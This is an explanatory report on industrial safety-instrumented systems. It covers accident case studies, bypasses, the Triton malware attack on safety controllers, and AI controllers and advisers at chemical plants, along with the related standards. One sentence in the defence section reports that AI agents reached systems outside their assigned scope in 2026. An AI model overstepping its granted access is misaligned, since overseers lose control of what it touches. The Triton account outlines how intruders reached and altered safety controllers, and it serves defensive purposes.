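The gauge's three alarms could not sound because they all used its stuck reading. After the gauge stuck, about 1,400 cubic metres, almost a quarter of the tank's capacity, flowed in at 550 cubic metres an hour before the tank overflowed. Shortly before the explosion, the flow rose to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. More than 250,000 litres escaped, and in the still air the vapour cloud spread to a diameter of about 360 metres. The fire burned for five days. Over 40 people were injured but nobody died, partly because the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet early on a Sunday.

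The high-level switch did nothing because of its test lever. In normal use, the tank's floating lid would rise until it lifted a hanging weight, which moved a magnet and triggered the switch. The lever let technicians test the switch without filling the tank, and it had three positions:

- Horizontal was the working position.
- Up triggered the switch as if the lid had arrived, to test the alarm circuit.
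- Down disabled the switch on this tank. The position existed because customers could also use the same model to detect low levels.

A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal. The designer, TAV Engineering, did not explain how important the padlock was, and the installer, Motherwell Control Systems, seems to have thought that it only prevented tampering. Motherwell left it off, so after a periodic test, a technician could leave the lever down, or it could drop by itself. The test could therefore create a dangerous failure just after showing that the switch worked. The PFD formulas, however, assume that a device works after every test.

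The gauge stuck 14 times between 31 August and the accident, about once a week. Designers commonly assume that a control loop fails dangerously once in ten years. Most of the gauge's failures did not require the switch to act, because a stuck gauge can cause an overflow only if the tank is nearly full and still filling. But with a failure about every week, one was likely to happen under those conditions before long. Supervisors sometimes freed the gauge by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and they did not always log the fault. The operations manager didn't know how often the gauge stuck.

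The supervisors' screen also had a red emergency stop button for the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this. For two of the three incoming pipelines, the only other ways to stop the flow in an emergency were a telephone call to another terminal, a call point on the neighbouring site or the high-level switch. The tank had also stayed in use for almost three months in 2004 after staff learned that its previous high-level switch didn't work.

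An alarm might have revealed the stuck gauge, which showed a constant level for two and a half hours while Tank 912 was supposed to be filling. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the gauging system could compare the intended movement of the level with the actual movement and raise an alarm when they differed, but the operators had not set up this function correctly for the tank.

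The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, which supervised the investigation, published *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007) four years before the official account. The board called for similar sites to have an automatic, high-integrity overfill prevention system that is "physically and electrically separate and independent from the tank gauging system". Process Engineering's *Buncefield board demands major safety changes* reports that the board also wanted the means of stopping the flow to be separate. An earlier task group of regulators and companies had not gone as far as recommending automatic systems, and the board acknowledged that its standard was significantly higher than the industry's usual practice.

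This recommendation would not have been enough to prevent the accident at Buncefield, because Tank 912 already had an automatic switch that was separate from the gauge, but nobody at the site understood how the switch worked. The board dealt with that problem more directly in another recommendation, which asked operators to review how they test overfill protection and how they approve changes to equipment. TAV added a pin that stops the lever from moving below horizontal, so the switch no longer depends on a technician remembering to fit a padlock.

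### Institute, West Virginia, 2008

People at the Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, deliberately overrode the protection, whereas nobody at Buncefield intended to disable the switch. A vessel exploded at the Bayer plant on 28 August 2008, killing two workers and injuring eight, according to CSB's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011).

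The vessel, called a residue treater, broke down leftover methomyl, a pesticide, in hot solvent. The solvent had to be hot before the methomyl was added, so that the methomyl would break down soon after it entered and release its heat gradually. If methomyl enters a vessel that is too cold, it accumulates, and a later rise in temperature can make all of it break down at once. According to EHS Today's *CSB*, an interlock was designed to stop anyone from adding methomyl residue before the vessel contained clean solvent at the minimum safe temperature.

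The interlock was meant to keep methomyl out of a cold vessel. It blocked an operator's action until conditions were safe, whereas the reactor's safety function trips the plant when pressure rises. Staff bypassed the interlock while restarting the unit. Residue entered the treater too early, and the runaway reaction burst it. Solvent sprayed out and caught fire.

The bypass was one of several shortcuts in the restart. According to CSB, the company had not reviewed and approved the operating procedures, had not trained the operators adequately and had not properly configured the control board for a recently upgraded computer control system. The staff discovered only after start-up had begun that important equipment and instruments were missing. The monitors for methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas used in the unit, were also out of service, but the company's emergency staff presumed they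 were working.

CSB recommended that Bayer revise its procedures to cover every operating mode, including start-up, temporary operation and emergency shutdown (CSB, *Accident*). It also urged the state to regulate chemical plants more closely (CSB, 2011).

### When a bypass is legitimate

Plants need bypasses for some repairs and start-ups. A technician has to disconnect the reactor's safety transmitter to repair it, and without a bypass this would trip the reactor. Some trips would also prevent equipment from starting. For example, a pump that trips on low flow could never start, because there is no flow until it runs. Designers usually solve this with a start-up bypass that ends after a set time or as soon as the flow is established.

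Bayer's override, by contrast, bypassed an interlock that existed specifically for the start-up, so the plant lost that protection when it was most needed.

Even short bypasses can make a trip much less reliable. The reactor's two-valve trip has a PFD of 0.0058, so bypassing it for 51 hours a year would double the chance that it misses a demand, if demands came evenly through the year. In practice they do not, and the accidents at Texas City and Institute both happened during start-up. If one demand in ten came during a bypass, the trip would miss at least those demands, so its risk reduction factor could not exceed 10, by the same rule as for a shared transmitter.

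Shutdown systems can also fail because someone forgets to remove a bypass. HSE's *Maintenance error* lists common maintenance failures, including omitted steps, wrongly set trip points and safety features left disconnected. It argues that companies can largely predict such errors and therefore manage them. For the reactor, a sensible bypass would cover one function, expire automatically, show on the operator's screen and require a named person's approval. While the bypass was active, someone would also have to watch an independent pressure gauge and have a working way to stop the feed.

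The information also has to reach the next shift. At Buncefield the handover form was designed for one of the three pipelines and recorded the situation at the end of the shift rather than events during it. Supervisors tried to allow 15 minutes for the handover, but they were not paid for it. A bypass mentioned only in conversation could easily have been forgotten under these conditions.

### Five kinds of failure

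The causes fall into five groups, although one accident can involve several of them. The accidents above include clear examples of four. One group is common cause, as at Buncefield, where three alarms relied on one gauge. In May 2026, safety valves that were meant to be redundant also failed from a common cause at the Cofrentes nuclear plant in Spain. The plant had installed them during its 2025 refuelling, and tests then did not reveal the fault. The event had no actual consequences, but the Laka Foundation, a Dutch archive on nuclear energy, reproduces an assessment that raised its severity rating by one level because of the common cause.

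| Kind of failure | Examples | How to find it before a demand |
|---|---|---|
| Absent function | No automatic stop on high level at Texas City; unconnected stop button at Buncefield | Work back from each possible accident to the device that would stop it, then operate that device |
| Hidden failure | Buncefield's high-level switch; riser valves that fail their tests | Proof test, followed by a check that the device is back in its working position |
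| Bypass | Bayer's interlock | Display and log every bypass, and compare the log with the plant |
| Wrong specification | Texas City's transmitter, calibrated for a different density | Compare the instrument's settings with the actual process, or its reading with another measurement |
| Shared cause | Buncefield's three alarms on one gauge; the Cofrentes valves | Trace each safeguard back to its sensor, supplier and maintenance |

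An ordinary PFD calculation covers wear and some shared causes of failure. It leaves out missing safety functions and wrong specifications, and it includes bypasses only if someone records how long they last. In the HSE study, specification alone accounted for more incidents than operation, maintenance and installation together. A company that spends its safety budget on better valves could therefore fail to address its largest source of failure.

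Failures in different groups also interact. Buncefield's supervisors relied more heavily on the gauge because the switch was often inoperable, but the gauge was unreliable too, which made the site more dependent on the switch. Each problem looked tolerable to someone who believed the other device was working. The COMAH Competent Authority criticised managers for failing to examine the two problems together.

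### What accident reports leave out

Accidents are investigated and documented far more thoroughly than successful trips. For Texas City, CSB's team interviewed 370 witnesses and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and the Buncefield investigation lasted over four years. When a shutdown valve closes on time and the operators restart the unit the next day, the trip usually gets only a line in the plant's own event log.

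This makes it impossible to calculate a failure probability from accident reports alone. Suppose a large group of plants like the reactor experiences 1,000 demands, and the trip has a PFD of 0.0058. About six demands lead to overpressure and the other 994 end in a safe shutdown. The accident reports cover only the six failures, so they show a failure rate of 100%. If the PFD were ten times higher, the reports would cover about 58 failures and still show a rate of 100%.

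Another bias arises because investigators concentrate on events that killed people or could easily have done so. For instance, *Safety performance indicators* (2026), from the International Association of Oil & Gas Producers (IOGP), collects narratives of fatal and high-potential events. The companies involved write these accounts, so they may be less critical than an outside inquiry. Bypasses that ended without incident are rarely reported, so the published record can show how a bypass leads to an explosion but not how often staff use one safely.

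Norway's test data avoid some of these problems because companies report successful tests as well as failures. But a test is easier than a real demand. It normally happens at a planned time, with technicians present, and the valve may not face the pressure, flow or deposits of a real emergency. To measure how well shutdown systems work in service, companies would need to publish a record of every real demand, whether or not the trip succeeded, and how many hours each function was bypassed.

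## Can an attacker on the plant network disable the safety system?

Reliability calculations cover only accidental failures, such as a valve sticking or a technician forgetting to put a lever back. An intruder can choose what fails and when, so a low probability of failure on demand (PFD) is little evidence that a safety system would withstand an attack. In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reached the safety controllers over the network and installed malware known as Triton, Trisis or HatMan. The plant shut down safely, but only because the malware had bugs.

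### The Triton attack

The US indictment does not name the plant. Hart Energy, an energy news publisher, reports that the British government placed it in Saudi Arabia and that earlier accounts identified it as the Petro Rabigh refinery complex on the Red Sea. Its safety system used Triconex Tricon controllers from the French company Schneider Electric. The attackers infected six of them, according to the security news site Dark Reading, which later reported that the plant's Triconex systems monitored tasks such as burner management and sulphur recovery, where a malfunction could have caused explosions and released toxic gas.

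The intruders got into the company's office computers through a poorly configured firewall, then moved to the plant networks that housed the safety systems, according to E&E News, which interviewed a member of the response team. Investigators quoted by Computer Weekly say the intruders spent almost a year in the networks before they gained access to the safety system's engineering workstation. Anyone who controls that computer can change the programs in the safety controllers.

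Each Tricon also has a physical key switch. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), a US government security advisory, explains that the malware needed access to the safety network and a key switch in the "PROGRAM" position. The advisory does not describe the plant, but it implies that the switches on the infected controllers were in that position when the malware arrived, whether through carelessness or because somebody was working on the program. CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), an analysis by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, found that an infected controller accepted the intruders' commands whatever the position of the key, so turning the key back later would not have locked them out.

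At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August 2017, two emergency shutdown systems took part of the complex offline, while the control-room engineers saw nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant. The E&E News story, whose opening appears in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *The Inside Story Of The World's Most Dangerous Malware*, describes this as a last effort to prevent a gas release and an explosion. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) instead attributes the shutdown to bugs in the malware. Several controllers detected the resulting anomaly and the plant went to its safe state, which would make the shutdown a spurious trip. Miller, Brubaker and colleagues at FireEye, the security company whose Mandiant team investigated the attack, also say in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK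 Mapping* (2019) that the attackers caused the shutdown inadvertently.

The indictment mentions two automatic shutdowns, and the FBI dates the attacks to June and August. If one shutdown happened in each month, whoever investigated the first one missed the malware.

The controllers' self-checks turned an internal fault into a shutdown, but the attack they caught was badly made. When CISA tested a copy of the malware with its known bugs fixed, the copy could run code the testers chose on a Tricon. Malware of that quality might have stayed in the plant's controllers until the plant needed an emergency shutdown.

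E&E News describes a "state of panic" during the response, when nobody could rule out a malicious insider. The responders also found a good deal of other malware. According to the FBI, the intruders got back into a file server after the August attack to learn how the plant was responding. By April 2019, Miller and colleagues were dealing with the same attacker at a second facility.

### The indictment and the sanctions

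The US government attributes Triton to a Russian state research institute, the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, which the US Treasury sanctioned on 23 October 2020. The sanctions block any property of the institute under US jurisdiction and generally prohibit Americans from doing business with it, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *OFAC sanctions Russian government research institution connected to malware* (2020).

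A grand jury indicted one of its programmers, Evgeny Gladkikh, in June 2021, and prosecutors unsealed the charges in March 2022. According to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, he and others hacked the refinery between May and September 2017. The following year, they allegedly researched similar refineries in the United States and tried and failed to hack the computers of the company that owned them. Two of the three counts carry up to 20 years in prison and the third up to five. No court has tested these allegations. Later in March 2022, the Treasury sanctioned Gladkikh, the institute's director and his deputy, according to CyberScoop's *Treasury sanctions Russian research center blamed for Trisis malware*.

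### When one intruder causes the demand and removes the protection

The Saudi plant's safety controllers were separate machines from its control system, and the intruders reached both. Tripwire, a security company, reports that FireEye found the intruders had access to the distributed control system, the computers operators use to run the process. They could have shut the plant down from there. Because they chose to go on to the safety system, FireEye concluded that they wanted to cause as much damage as possible.

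CISA considers it very likely that somebody also developed a component to disrupt the control system during the attack on the safety controller, but says that this component "has not yet been revealed". The case therefore proves that an intruder can take over a safety controller through a network. We can only infer that the same intruder could also have driven the process into danger, but the inference is strong because the intruder had access to the control system.

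On the example reactor, an intruder with this much access could open the feed valve, show a steady 10 bar on the control screen, silence the 11 bar alarm if it reaches the operator through the control system, and stop the logic solver from tripping at 14 bar. The layer of protection analysis assumed that these safeguards fail separately. With the two-valve trip and an alarm that fails one time in ten, accidental failures lead to 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.0058, or 0.000058 overpressures a year. Let A be the number of attacks a year that cause the demand and also disable the alarm and the trip. The total is then

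0.000058 + A

The company tolerates at most 0.0001 a year, so A would have to stay below 0.000042, or less than one successful attack in about 24,000 years. No plant operator could support that figure with evidence, because attack rates depend on politics and on who wants to attack the plant, and they can change within months. Adding transmitters, valves or identical logic solvers would lower the first term but not A.

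An attacker can also wait for the right moment, which a probability doesn't account for. Suppose technicians turn the reactor's key to the programming position for 40 hours a year. A random event has about one chance in 220 of falling in those hours, but an intruder who has already spent a year in the network can wait for the next program change.

### What each defence stops

Official advice combines several defences, because each one leaves some routes open.

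| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Key switch in the run position | New programs sent over the network | Attacks during program changes; commands to a controller that is already infected |
| Engineering workstation connected only to the safety network | Intruders who come through the office or control network | Infected USB drives and laptops; a dishonest engineer |
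| One-way data link | Any message into the safety system through that link | Other connections, removable media and people on site |
| Network zones with firewalls | Traffic that the rules forbid | Wrong rules, stolen passwords and misuse of permitted traffic |
| Pressure switch and relay, or relief valve | Any network attack on that one function | Hazards that the device doesn't detect; somebody with tools |

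A key switch is cheap and most plants with such controllers already have one, so the main task is to manage it. The FBI recommends a formal procedure for changing the switch's position, regular audits of the keys, and an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a controller is in the programming position. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also advises staff to remove the key and lock it away. An intruder in the control system might be able to suppress the on-screen alarm, so a lamp wired directly to the switch would be more dependable. The CISA finding about infected controllers also matters to anyone buying a new system. If the controller's own software reads and enforces the key position, the key protects the controller only while that software is intact. A switch that physically cuts the circuit for writing to memory would not have this weakness.

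The workstation deserves at least as much attention as the controller. Some Tricon models can restrict which network addresses may send them commands, and later ones accept only digitally signed programs. CISA considers neither measure effective prevention. An attacker with access to the workstation already has a permitted address, and the certificates for signing programs are stored on the same computer. ICS-CERT therefore advises connecting the workstation only to the safety network and scanning every USB drive and disc before use. This rules out the shared workstation in some integrated systems. It also slows work, because an engineer can't fix the program from an office or let the supplier log in remotely.

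A one-way link, also called a data diode or unidirectional gateway, lets the safety system send out its state without receiving anything. In a typical design, a light source on the safety side shines down an optical fibre to a detector on the other side, and there is no fibre back. Unlike a firewall, the link can't let traffic in because of a wrong setting. Nobody can set a bypass or reset the safety system from the control network, so the reactor's operators would need hardwired switches for these, or would have to walk to the cabinet.

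IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, divides a plant's equipment into zones with common security needs and controls the connections between them. A safety system in its own zone is harder to reach than one on the general plant network, but the protection depends on the firewall rules. At the Saudi plant, attackers got in through a badly configured firewall. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (April 2026), a guide published with four other US departments and agencies, recommends separating control systems from safety systems, but warns against equipment whose security assumes an air gap or a divided network. People bridge air gaps with removable media and misconfigure networks. Under "zero trust", a system checks each user and device every time, instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. The guide also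 advises against linking the office and plant login systems, because a password stolen in one would then work in the other.

Zero trust is harder to apply in a plant than in an office. Much of the equipment is decades old and can't check who is sending a command. The guide suggests putting the checks in front of these old devices, for example in a single hardened computer that all remote users must go through. It also calls for emergency access, because a login that keeps an operator from a control during a process upset is a hazard.

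Whichever of these defences a plant uses, its engineers need a list of everything that can write to the safety system, directly or through another machine. AI agents reached systems outside their assigned scope in 2026, so engineers should check an AI controller's write access in the same way.

Replacing vulnerable controllers also reduces the risk, but doesn't eliminate it. In June 2018, Schneider Electric released a controller version that fixed the weakness Triton used, but in 2022 the FBI said older controllers were still in use. It also warned that somebody could design a similar attack against other manufacturers' safety systems. ICS-CERT notes that exploiting the weakness takes a high level of skill, which limits the number of possible attackers but doesn't rule out a government.

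### Devices that nobody can reprogram

CISA writes that people could be harmed if the control and safety systems failed together, "barring the presence of additional safety mechanisms". It doesn't list these mechanisms, but a relief valve or a pressure switch wired to a relay would qualify, since neither can receive messages over the network.

On the reactor, the relay helps only if its contact is wired in series with the safety computer's output, so that it cuts the current to the solenoid valves even if an intruder is holding that output on. If the relay only sent a signal to the safety computer, the intruder could make the computer ignore it.

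Suppose this path fails once in 100 demands. The overpressure rate becomes at most

0.000058 + 0.01 × A

and the company can meet its limit if A is below 0.0042, or one successful attack in about 240 years. Nobody can measure that rate either, but the plant no longer needs an almost perfect record against attackers.

The calculation covers only overpressure from too much feed. The reactor's loss-of-cooling function needs a program, so it remains exposed to attack. An intruder who had studied the plant for a year would notice this and might stop the cooling instead of opening the feed valve. By the time the pressure switch acted, the vessel could already contain enough unreacted material to burst it. A fixed limit on the amount of feed, such as a feed tank too small to hold a hazardous quantity, would reduce this danger without a program. Engineers therefore have to identify the worst thing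 an intruder could do with the controls and check that some device outside the network would stop it.

Operators also need a plan for discovering an intruder while the plant is running. CISA's 2026 guide suggests that if the safety network is compromised, shutting down can limit the harm to lost money, but that a compromised workstation may not justify a shutdown if it is already disconnected. Operators can't count on an infected logic solver to shut the plant down. A hardwired push-button would still work, provided the process becomes safe when the feed stops.

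## Where is AI used in plant control, and what do the rules allow?

Even without an intruder, a plant can receive harmful commands if an AI makes a mistake. How much harm the mistake can do depends on the AI's role. On the example reactor, an AI adviser might warn that the pressure will reach 11 bar in ten minutes and suggest cutting the feed. The operator can reject the advice if it is bad. An AI controller might lower the set point from 10 bar to 9.8, or move the feed valve itself. If it opens the valve too far, the trip has to act. An AI inside the safety system would help decide whether the shutdown valves close at 14 bar. If it wrongly kept them open, only the relief valve would be left to limit the pressure.

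Companies have reported AI in the first two roles at working plants. Almost all the figures come from the companies that sell the systems or run the plants.

### Controllers that act without approval

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, has used AI to control part of its Yokkaichi plant for more than four years. The AI runs a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber. Operators previously adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Ordinary feedback controllers had not achieved both. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* covers a conference talk on the project by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa, the automation company that supplied the AI, held the conference and sponsored the article.

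The AI uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually learns to choose the actions that score well. Engineers trained it on a simulator built from plant data, using an algorithm that Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Takamitsu Matsubara of the institute says in Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials' announcement (Yokogawa, 2023) that the key is how engineers design the scoring rule. If the rule rewarded output and ignored pressure, the AI would learn to run the reactor close to its trip point.

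The companies gave the AI control in stages. Engineers first reviewed its behaviour and sent it back for more training if they couldn't explain an action or saw no clear energy benefit. For the next six months it only made recommendations, and operators chose which ones to type into the control system. After that it moved the valves directly, within fixed limits, and operators could switch it off at any time.

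In its first continuous test, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, the AI ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Over the following year, it handled outdoor temperature changes of about 40°C and cut the steam used to maintain the liquid level by 40% compared with manual control. ENEOS Materials chose this task because conventional controllers did it badly, so a company with a well-tuned conventional controller should expect a smaller saving.

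Sakura says that the AI has since run through regular shutdowns and maintenance without any model-related problems. That is a good record, but four years on one column can't show that dangerous failures are rare. If failures come at a constant rate, four years without one can rule out only rates above 0.75 a year with 95% confidence. To support the failure rate of 0.1 a year that IEC 61511 allows for an ordinary control system, the AI would need to run for 30 years without a failure, or for three years on ten similar columns.

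In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger installation at the oil company Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several AI agents with the same learning algorithm jointly control the unit that removes acid gases, such as hydrogen sulphide, from natural gas. Yokogawa again trained the agents on a simulator, then introduced them in three phases. It reports that the unit uses 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5% less power, and that operators intervene much less often. Yokogawa calls these results initial and says a detailed evaluation is under way. An Aramco executive praises the project in the same announcement but gives no figures.

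A simulator contains only the disturbances its builders thought of, so it matters how the agents handle others. *AI agency*, an Engineer Live trade article on Fadhili, says the agents adapt to scenarios outside their training. In its own definition, Yokogawa claims only that such an AI can handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent".

### Honeywell's agents at Borouge

Honeywell, an American automation company, has developed a product that can either advise or act. The petrochemical company Borouge tried it at its Ruwais complex in Abu Dhabi. In January 2026, Borouge announced that the trial, run in live production, had shown the potential to raise efficiency by up to 20%, reduce downtime by 20% and lower operating costs by up to 15% (Hydrocarbon Engineering, *Borouge advances AI operations at Ruwais facility*, 2026). Borouge presented these figures as estimates, not measured gains.

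In June, Honeywell (2026) launched the product as Experion Cognition and said it "brings autonomous control rooms into production". Borouge was still planning further work to demonstrate the potential. Honeywell's product manager, Colin Hams, told customers the same month that process control was in the very early stages of adopting AI.

Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) describes the product's software agents. One looks for sensors whose readings have frozen or drifted but still look plausible, a second searches past data for unusual patterns across the process, and a third follows fixed rules. A small language model turns the plant's written procedures into automated instructions, and interviews the engineers if there is no written procedure. The plant's experts check each set of instructions before operators can use it, so the language model doesn't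 generate a new response during an emergency. The agents can then guide the operator through the response or, for approved actions, carry it out themselves.

The sensor agent could make a plant safer, because a frozen reading started the example accident on the reactor and kept the alarms from sounding at Buncefield. When a reading drifts, the agent can replace it with a calculated value. On the reactor, it might detect that the pressure transmitter had stuck and estimate the real pressure from the feed flow and temperature. The controller would then stop opening the feed valve, and the trip would not be needed. But the estimate is not a measurement, and if it were too low, the controller would open the valve.

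The plant would have to isolate this function from the safety transmitter. An AI that can replace the reading the logic solver relies on is part of the safety function, even if the supplier sells it as a control-room tool.

### Advisers

At TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, another Honeywell tool warns operators and leaves the response to them. It watches a delayed coking unit, which heats heavy oil residues until they break down into lighter products and solid coke. Dips in steam pressure used to stop a compressor and shut down the unit. Honeywell (2025) reports that the tool forecast five events, on average 12 minutes before an alarm. Control Global's *Honeywell’s predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025), which covers a talk by TotalEnergies engineer Frederic Robert at a Honeywell conference, reports that operators used the warnings to switch off less important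 equipment, which kept the compressor running.

Neither company says how many dips the tool missed or how many of its warnings were false. Even if it caught five dips out of five, it could still catch only 55% in the long run. The team tested another prediction, about removing coke from the heating coils, on a single event. Robert would also like 15 to 25 minutes' warning of a loss of steam, so the present 12 minutes is not always comfortable.

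Honeywell has since expanded the pilot. Oil & Gas Journal's *TotalEnergies Port Arthur complex expands use of AI-assisted technology* reports that the company wants to give staff two years into their careers the insight of 20-year veterans. An adviser can affect safety here because inexperienced operators are less likely to notice bad advice. Part of the Port Arthur project suggests responses to alarms, based on operators' past actions. On the reactor, an adviser that told the operator to wait after the 11 bar alarm could defeat that protection layer without operating a valve.

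Evonik, a German chemical company, also keeps its operators in charge. Chemical Processing reported in November 2026 that its Oxeno business had introduced AI models at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. The models combine machine learning with equations for the process, and draw on more than a million simulations that Evonik ran in advance. They recommend operating conditions within seconds, and operators review the recommendations before changing anything. Evonik's researchers found that average daily steam use in one distillation process fell 6% after operators got a dashboard based on the models in late 2024. Other changes at the plant may account for some of the saving, because the researchers compared steam use only before and after the dashboard was introduced. They published the method and the result in a journal, which most companies have not done.

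In Singapore, Evonik is also testing deep-learning software from the American company Imubit. The production head quoted in GlobeNewswire's *Evonik and Imubit launch AI pilot in Singapore* (2026) describes that pilot, too, as a trial of decision support. At Marl and Antwerp, however, Evonik is developing a way to transfer the models' results to the control system automatically. If operators no longer had to approve those results, the same models would be controlling the process instead of advising on it, and the company would need to reassess how often the process might require a trip.

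### Whether the safety systems stayed in place

None of the companies describes an AI that replaces a safety system or takes part in the decision to trip. But their accounts differ in how much they reveal about the protection behind the AI:

| Site | Can the AI act without approval? | Who reports the results | What they say about existing protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials, Yokkaichi | Yes | ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa | Alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stayed active |
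| Aramco, Fadhili | Yes | Yokogawa | The AI works through the existing control system, to make use of the plant's safety functions |
| Borouge, Ruwais | Yes, for some actions | Borouge and Honeywell | No details for this site |
| TotalEnergies, Port Arthur | No | Honeywell and a TotalEnergies engineer | No details, but the tool only advises |
| Evonik Oxeno, Marl and Antwerp | No | Evonik | No details, but operators make the changes |

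ENEOS Materials gives the clearest account. Sakura said that the AI was "never the only safety barrier". Engineer Live goes further than Yokogawa and states that the Fadhili plant's safety and interlock functions remained fully intact, but the article gives no separate evidence.

Even these statements leave out whether the interlocks are rules in the control system, which get limited credit for risk reduction, or part of an independent SIS. An engineer would want to know this most. Plants that handle butadiene or hydrogen sulphide very probably have an independent SIS, but neither ENEOS Materials nor Yokogawa says which sensors, valves or networks the AI shares with it.

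Honeywell has been more specific about its products in general. In Control Global's *Experion updates advance modular upgrades, AI operations and cybersecurity* (2026), its marketing manager Johan School says that by default the control environment has no access to the safety controller, its databases or its program. The safety controller sends data out so that operators can see everything in one window. This is the right direction for the data to flow, but a default can be changed, so a buyer should find out who can change it and whether anyone has.

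### What the cybersecurity agencies recommend

On 3 December 2025, CISA and eight other government agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which gives owners of critical infrastructure advice on AI. The other agencies were the FBI, part of the US National Security Agency, and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. "Operational technology" means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment.

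The agencies' strongest warning concerns large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. They write that AI such as these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone and can invent plausible but false information. They are less strict about smaller predictive models. Their list of established and potential uses of AI in local controllers includes simple models that detect anomalies or help maintain a known safe state. It is therefore unclear how far the warning extends to a reinforcement-learning controller such as Yokogawa's.

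The agencies also advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. They point out that when an AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Having an operator approve each command would not protect the reactor in the minute it takes the pressure to go from 14 to 16 bar. Approval is feasible on the ENEOS Materials column, where adjustments are made every 15 minutes, and operators gave it for six months. The company then stopped requiring approval because it wanted to free operators from these adjustments. The agencies' advice allows this because they recommend only limiting such control.

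Yokogawa argues that removing manual work prevents human error and reduces stress. The agencies warn that operators who rely on AI can lose the skills they need when it fails. Both effects are plausible. The agencies also recommend that every process run with AI be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, but manual control is a weaker fallback if operators have lost those skills. ENEOS Materials has such a fallback, but conventional automation could not run this part of the column before the AI arrived, so operators would have to adjust the two valves by hand again. After four years, some of them may never have done it. Operators at a plant in this position would need to practise, for example by switching off the AI for one shift a month.

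Several of the other recommendations would help a safety engineer directly. The agencies want owners to:

- set thresholds for the AI's performance, below which the plant returns to its non-AI controls
- add the AI's possible failures, and ways to bypass or replace it, to the plant's safety procedures
- log the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity of its own, so that investigators can tell its actions from those of people and other machines
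- send data out of the plant network to the AI, instead of giving the AI permanent access to the network

The last item suits AI that only gives advice better than AI that controls the plant. An AI that moves a valve needs a way to send commands into the plant, and engineers have to restrict that path to the values the AI is meant to change.

The agencies state that the document imposes no requirements and does not override existing law. A company that lets an AI run without supervision therefore breaks no rule in the document, but a regulator or an insurer could still ask why it ignored the advice.

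### May AI be part of a safety function?

For process plants, the international standards organisations have published guidance on this question but are still writing the requirements.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), gives guidance on three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in control of equipment that conventional safety functions protect, and in tools that help engineers design safety functions. An independent trip that protects equipment run by an AI controller falls under the second. Nemko's *ISO/IEC TR 5469* explains that a technical report offers information and good practice, so nobody can certify that a product complies with it, as they can with a standard.

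The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that would give the necessary assurance. No such methods are known for Class III. A short set of decision rules that engineers can read line by line might belong in Class I, while a large neural network would be in Class II at best.

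A second scale, from A to D, describes how the AI is used. At level A the AI is part of the safety system, and the report distinguishes AI that can make the system's decisions from AI that cannot, such as a diagnostic tool. Level B covers AI that engineers use during development. At level C the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and at level D it is separated so that it cannot affect it at all. An AI controller on the reactor would probably belong at level C even with a completely separate trip, because its mistakes would determine how often the trip has to act.

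The requirements will come in a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. DIN, the German standards body, lists Part 1 as a project that began in February 2025. According to DIN's entry, *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 covers the same three arrangements as the report, and engineers are meant to use it alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's record of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. A company can read these drafts for ideas, but the final text may differ.

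IEC 61508 is also being revised. The current edition, the second, dates from 2010, and the 61508 Association expects the third in early 2027. Voting on Part 1 of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to a public index of IEC projects that still lists it as in development. The new Part 3, on software, has a separate annex of guidance on what the IEC summary of changes calls "data driven systems". These are systems whose behaviour depends on data as well as on the program, such as trained models. The guidance will help engineers make a case for a trained model, but will not by itself give them a recognised way to prove a safety integrity level.

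Anyone who wants to put AI into a safety function has to meet requirements written for conventional systems. They might be able to meet the numerical ones. To support a PFD of 0.01 with 95% confidence, a model would need to pass about 300 simulated demands without a failure, and a simulator could run those in a day. It is harder to show that the simulated demands resemble the ones the plant will produce. If the simulator leaves out a side reaction, a model that passes every test may still fail when that reaction occurs.

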